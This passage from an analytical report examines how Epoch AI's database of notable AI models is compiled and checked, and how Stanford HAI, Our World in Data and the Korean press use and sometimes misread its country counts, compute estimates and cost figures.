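Under Epoch AI's 2024 guide, contributors had to say where in a paper they found each number and link to a notebook if the calculation was long. Reviewers then checked that the mandatory fields were complete, that the confidence level was suitable, and that the model's size and compute seemed reasonable compared with those of its peers. They did not have to repeat all the work, although the guide advised them to check a new contributor's entries thoroughly. Comparing a model with its peers is a good way to catch a misplaced power of ten, but it would probably miss an error that made an unusual model look normal.

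New entries were marked "Unverified" until the database manager had reviewed them. Staff raised suspected errors as comments on the relevant cell, and if they could not find the correct value, they marked the entry "Wrong". Entries with either label did not appear in the notable view. The manager also arranged periodic spot checks, but the guide doesn't give their schedule or results. Epoch AI gives an error rate for one field, number format, which a language model fills in. The field was wrong for 4% of 192 test models. Members of the public can report mistakes by email.

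Reported training costs can be used as an outside check on the cost field, but not directly on the compute estimates. Cottier and colleagues found only two models whose developers had reported both computing resources and cost. The cost field counts the value that chips lose during a training run, plus the cost of energy. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's training cost at $40 million on this basis, although they estimated that the hardware had cost $800 million to buy.

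For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training log records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The database's method gave an estimate of $700,000, which is 65% too low, and cloud rental prices gave $1.5 million, which is 25% too low. For BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, the reported cost covers the whole project, so Cottier and colleagues estimated the final run's cost from its share of the project's energy use, at about $1.2 million. The database's method gave $800,000 or $900,000 (the paper has both figures), and cloud prices gave $2 million.

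Both results from the database's method fall within the uncertainty Cottier and colleagues give for it, a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs. Two models are a small sample, but both estimates were low. That makes sense if developers pay for more than depreciation and electricity, as anyone renting chips does. The cost listed for Llama 2-70B, $1,102,561.19, is far more precise than the method allows.

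### Missing figures

Many entries have no estimate at all. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported the following coverage for its 3,731 models:

| Field | Models with a value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

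The database covers fewer models for figures that require more inputs. A paper may state a model's parameter count, but an operation count also requires the amount of training data, and a cost estimate requires the type of chip, the chip hours and a price. Few models have a recorded utilization figure, so staff often have to assume one.

Compute figures are more often missing for closed models than for those with downloadable weights. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 selected AI systems, taking most compute figures from Epoch AI and Our World in Data. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had a compute figure, but 19 of the 27 closed systems did not, including every closed system from 2026. Costa chose the systems partly for the records available on them, so these proportions do not apply to the whole database. Compute is easier to estimate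 for downloadable models because anyone can count their parameters. If the developer has also disclosed the number of training tokens, the rule of 6 gives an estimate of the training compute.

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that half of the notable models Our World in Data tracks have no compute estimate, and that most of those are frontier models. An analyst who drops models with missing compute will therefore lose many of the largest ones. A trend fitted to the rest could flatten even while the biggest training runs kept growing.

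The gaps also limit studies that relate compute to performance. Costa wanted to compare training compute with time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Only seven of the 62 systems had both figures, and all seven were closed.

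## How Stanford, Our World in Data and the press use the data

Many people see Epoch AI's count of notable models in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI released the 2026 edition on 13 April. Its chapter on model development, *Research and Development* (2026), uses a copy of the database from 12 February. The chapter counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. It also cautions that Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is "not a census of all AI models".

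HAI later revised the chapter using a snapshot from 22 April. The new figures are in the full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026):

| Notable models | February snapshot | April snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 50 | 59 |
| China, 2025 | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea, 2025 | 5 | 8 |
| Canada, France, Hong Kong and United Kingdom, 2025 | 1 each | 1 each |
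| Singapore, 2025 | not listed | 1 |
| Sum of the places listed | 89 | 107 |
| All models, 2025 | 95 | 102 |
| All models, 2024 | 98 | 98 |

### How Stanford assigns models to countries

HAI credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution based there. A model by researchers in Beijing and California therefore counts once for China and once for the United States. In the April data, the places listed had 107 credits for 102 models, so at least five credits were duplicates. In the February data, they had 89 credits for 95 models, so at least six models were credited to none of those places.

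Between the two snapshots, the total rose by 7 models and the number of country credits rose by 18. New models alone would explain this only if most of them had authors in two or three countries. More likely, Epoch AI's staff filled in missing countries for some recent models between February and April.

The British count seems inconsistent with HAI's rule. Google had 12 notable models in 2025 by the February count, including those from DeepMind, which is based in London. If two of those models had London authors, the United Kingdom should have had more than one. HAI may in practice use the developer's home country, which is easier to determine when a company releases a model without a paper.

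### South Korea's count, from zero to eight

The South Korean government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and it watches the AI Index closely. South Korea had none of the foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) counted in the 2024 edition, according to Jang (장, 2026) in *韓 모델 또 누락* ("Korean models left out again"), an article for the news site ZDNet Korea. The United States had 109, China 20, the United Kingdom 8 and the United Arab Emirates 4. The science ministry protested through South Korea's consulate in San Francisco, naming models from Naver, LG, Samsung, Konan Technology and NCSoft that it said HAI had overlooked.

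In the 2025 edition, South Korea had one notable model, LG AI Research's Exaone 3.5. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'* (2025) described this as partial redemption after the previous year's humiliation. It compared the one notable model with the previous year's count of zero, although that count was of foundation models, a different category.

LG AI Research's *LG's EXAONE 3.5 listed in "Notable AI Models"* described the models on Epoch AI's list as rigorously evaluated and "deemed outstanding by researchers". This description is too generous, because a model can qualify on training cost alone. In July 2025, Epoch AI added three more LG models, including one that analyses pathology images. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* presented their selection as a good sign for the government's top-three goal.

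The count of five in April 2026 put South Korea third, behind the United States and China. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reported that the country had risen from fourth place, and quoted the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, crediting the new government's support for AI. South Korea had shared fourth place with Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia, with one model each. The article did not mention Epoch AI, the hand selection or the double counting. It also did not mention that four of the five models came from LG, which would have ranked third on its own.

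ZDNet Korea and the ministry asked HAI to check for missing models. On 23 April, the ministry announced that HAI would raise the count to eight. According to DigitalToday (2026), the ministry said this was because HAI's report had left models out. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) noted that five of the eight came from the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models.

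The original five models seem to have been four from LG and one from Naver. The additions would then be Upstage's Solar Open 100B, SK Telecom's A.X K1 and NC AI's Baeki, all from the government programme.

HAI updated its count by replacing its whole snapshot of Epoch AI's data with a newer one, which added three models to the Korean total, nine to the United States' and five to China's. The new snapshot dates from the day before the ministry's announcement, so Epoch AI's data must have included the three Korean models by then. It is unclear whether Epoch AI's staff made the changes at the ministry's request or as part of their daily updates.

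Some of the models may already have been in the database. Between the two snapshots, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia together gained five notable models and Korean developers gained three, but the total for industry rose by only six. Unless some of these were joint projects or Epoch AI removed other models, at least two of the eight were already in the February data, perhaps without a developer or country.

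Apart from the new figures, the only sign of the revision is the snapshot date in a footnote. The revised report is still dated April 2026, and the chapter's web page, also titled *Research and Development* (2026), lists the new American and Chinese counts with no note that they were revised. A citation of "the AI Index 2026" for a country's count is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the snapshot.

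Jang wrote that the correction had damaged the AI Index's credibility. The same revision raised the American and Chinese counts by about a sixth each, so the omissions were not limited to South Korea. South Korea stayed in third place because no country below it had more than one model.

Sha Sajadieh, the head of the AI Index, told Kim (김, 2026), in *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄*, that HAI does not rank countries overall and that a country's position depends on the indicator. Sajadieh also said that South Korea had what it needed to build competitive models, but that its Korean-language models had not yet reached the top of the global benchmarks HAI follows.

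To prevent further omissions, the ministry and the National Information Society Agency opened an AI policy centre on 30 June 2026, which will compile data on Korean models and supply it to foreign evaluators. Outsiders struggle to find every Korean model, partly because developers vary in what they publish. The centre should make South Korea's count more complete, but if other governments do not do the same, comparisons between countries will partly reflect which governments send in data.

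### The reported decline in 2025

In the original chapter, HAI wrote that developers had released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that releases had fallen in every major region. Its chart showed 98 models for 2024 and 95 for 2025. Within ten weeks, the April snapshot raised the count for 2025 to 102 and left 2024 at 98. HAI updated the chart but kept both statements, so the text of the revised report contradicts its figures.

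The reversal is due to backfilling, the addition of models after the year they were released. Backfilling usually affects the latest year most. In HAI's chart, the totals for each year from 2014 to 2024 are the same in both snapshots, and the entire net increase of seven is in 2025.

Over a full year, the effect is much larger. According to The Asia Business Daily, HAI's 2025 edition credited 40 models from 2024 to the United States, 15 to China, 3 to France and 1 each to Canada, Israel, Saudi Arabia and South Korea. These add up to 62, which only roughly measures the year's total because of double counting and possible omissions from the list. A year later, HAI put the total for 2024 at 98, which is 58% higher. HAI warns in a footnote that its totals "might not exactly match" those in the previous edition, but few readers would expect such a large difference.

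Comparing the first count for each year is fairer. On that basis, the number of notable models rose by about half, from roughly 62 for 2024 to 95 for 2025. The American count rose from 40 to 50 and the Chinese count doubled from 15 to 30. This is weak evidence of real growth, since Epoch AI's staff may have searched more thoroughly the second time, but it does not support the claim of a decline. If the 2025 count grows by the same proportion as the 2024 count did, it will reach about 150 in the next edition.

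### Our World in Data's chart of training compute

Besides its charts of large-scale models, Our World in Data uses Epoch AI's notable models for a scatter plot of training compute since 1950. Each dot is one model, plotted by release date and training compute in FLOP. The vertical axis is logarithmic, with each gridline marking a thousand times as much compute as the one below, so growth looks much gentler than it was.

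Our World in Data also separates the figures by origin, with blue dots for those that developers reported and brown dots for Epoch AI's indirect estimates. Most dots are brown. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Brown dots include both careful counts of operations for well-documented models and inferences from benchmark scores. Reported figures can also be very inaccurate, as the one for the original Transformer seems to be.

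Epoch AI's warning that its Speculative estimates may be off by a factor of about 30 changed slightly each time someone repeated it. In the Our World in Data article *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler, Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina (2026) warned that the estimates can be off "by a factor of 30 or more". This is correct for the Speculative figures, but a reader could easily apply it to every brown dot. In a shorter version for a personal newsletter, Ritchie wrote "as much as a factor of 30", which makes the figure a maximum. If Epoch AI's 90% intervals are right, about one Speculative estimate in ten is off by more than that.

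These are small errors, and both versions at least say that the figures are uncertain. The Korea Times did not warn readers that the country counts were uncertain.

### What developers no longer publish

Developers are publishing less of the information that all these estimates depend on. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 without their training code, and open-sourced that code for only four.

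The decline in disclosure extends beyond the figures Epoch AI collects. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents an index of how much AI companies disclose, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. They found that transparency had fallen since 2024, although it varied greatly between companies.

Missing figures already affect what HAI can conclude. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but HAI thinks this probably understates real growth because the leading developers have stopped reporting them. HAI also finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, but says it cannot fully confirm this for recent years because American developers have not reported their compute.

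HAI is more confident about the overall rise in training compute because it says outsiders can estimate it. That confidence seems misplaced for the newest models. Ritchie describes a timeline of leading models in which none has a compute figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate.

Our World in Data published its appeal for disclosure on 7 December 2026. In it, Bachler and colleagues asked AI companies to begin by publishing the training compute of each model, and argued that the law should require it. They cited OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who had said in September that the company wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had recently written that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Companies already have the compute figures, so they would not need to build a new reporting system. Ritchie adds that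 they have to track compute for regulators anyway.

The authors want the figures so they can separate two causes of AI progress, compute and what they call know-how, which covers better algorithms, better model designs and better use of the same chips. Growth in compute depends on chip factories, power plants and grid connections that can take years to build, and governments can restrict the supply of chips. If compute has driven most of the recent progress, these limits could eventually slow it. Know-how does not face the same limits, so if it has been the main cause, AI could keep improving quickly and leave governments little time to respond.

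The paper compares this with the Industrial Revolution, when better machines allowed growth without the obvious ceiling on growth from longer working hours.

Compute and know-how are harder to separate than the appeal suggests, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need chips. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the growth of know-how too, and a figure for the final run alone would leave out the compute spent on discovering those methods. Reliable published figures for successive models would still let researchers at least estimate how much performance had improved at a given level of compute.

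Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's newsletter, objected instead that companies would count FLOP in different ways, and that an operation on an older chip is not equivalent to one on a newer system. Regulators or researchers could reduce the first problem by agreeing on a counting rule and asking companies to state the number format. Even without a common rule, a reported figure that was off by a factor of two would be much better than a Speculative estimate.

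Bachler and colleagues see no good reason for companies to withhold a model's total training compute. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for keeping the model's size, training compute and other details private. Those reasons apply more strongly to a model's design and training data than to its total compute, which would not tell anyone how to build the model. The total would still have some commercial value, because competitors could compare it with the model's performance to judge how efficiently OpenAI trains.
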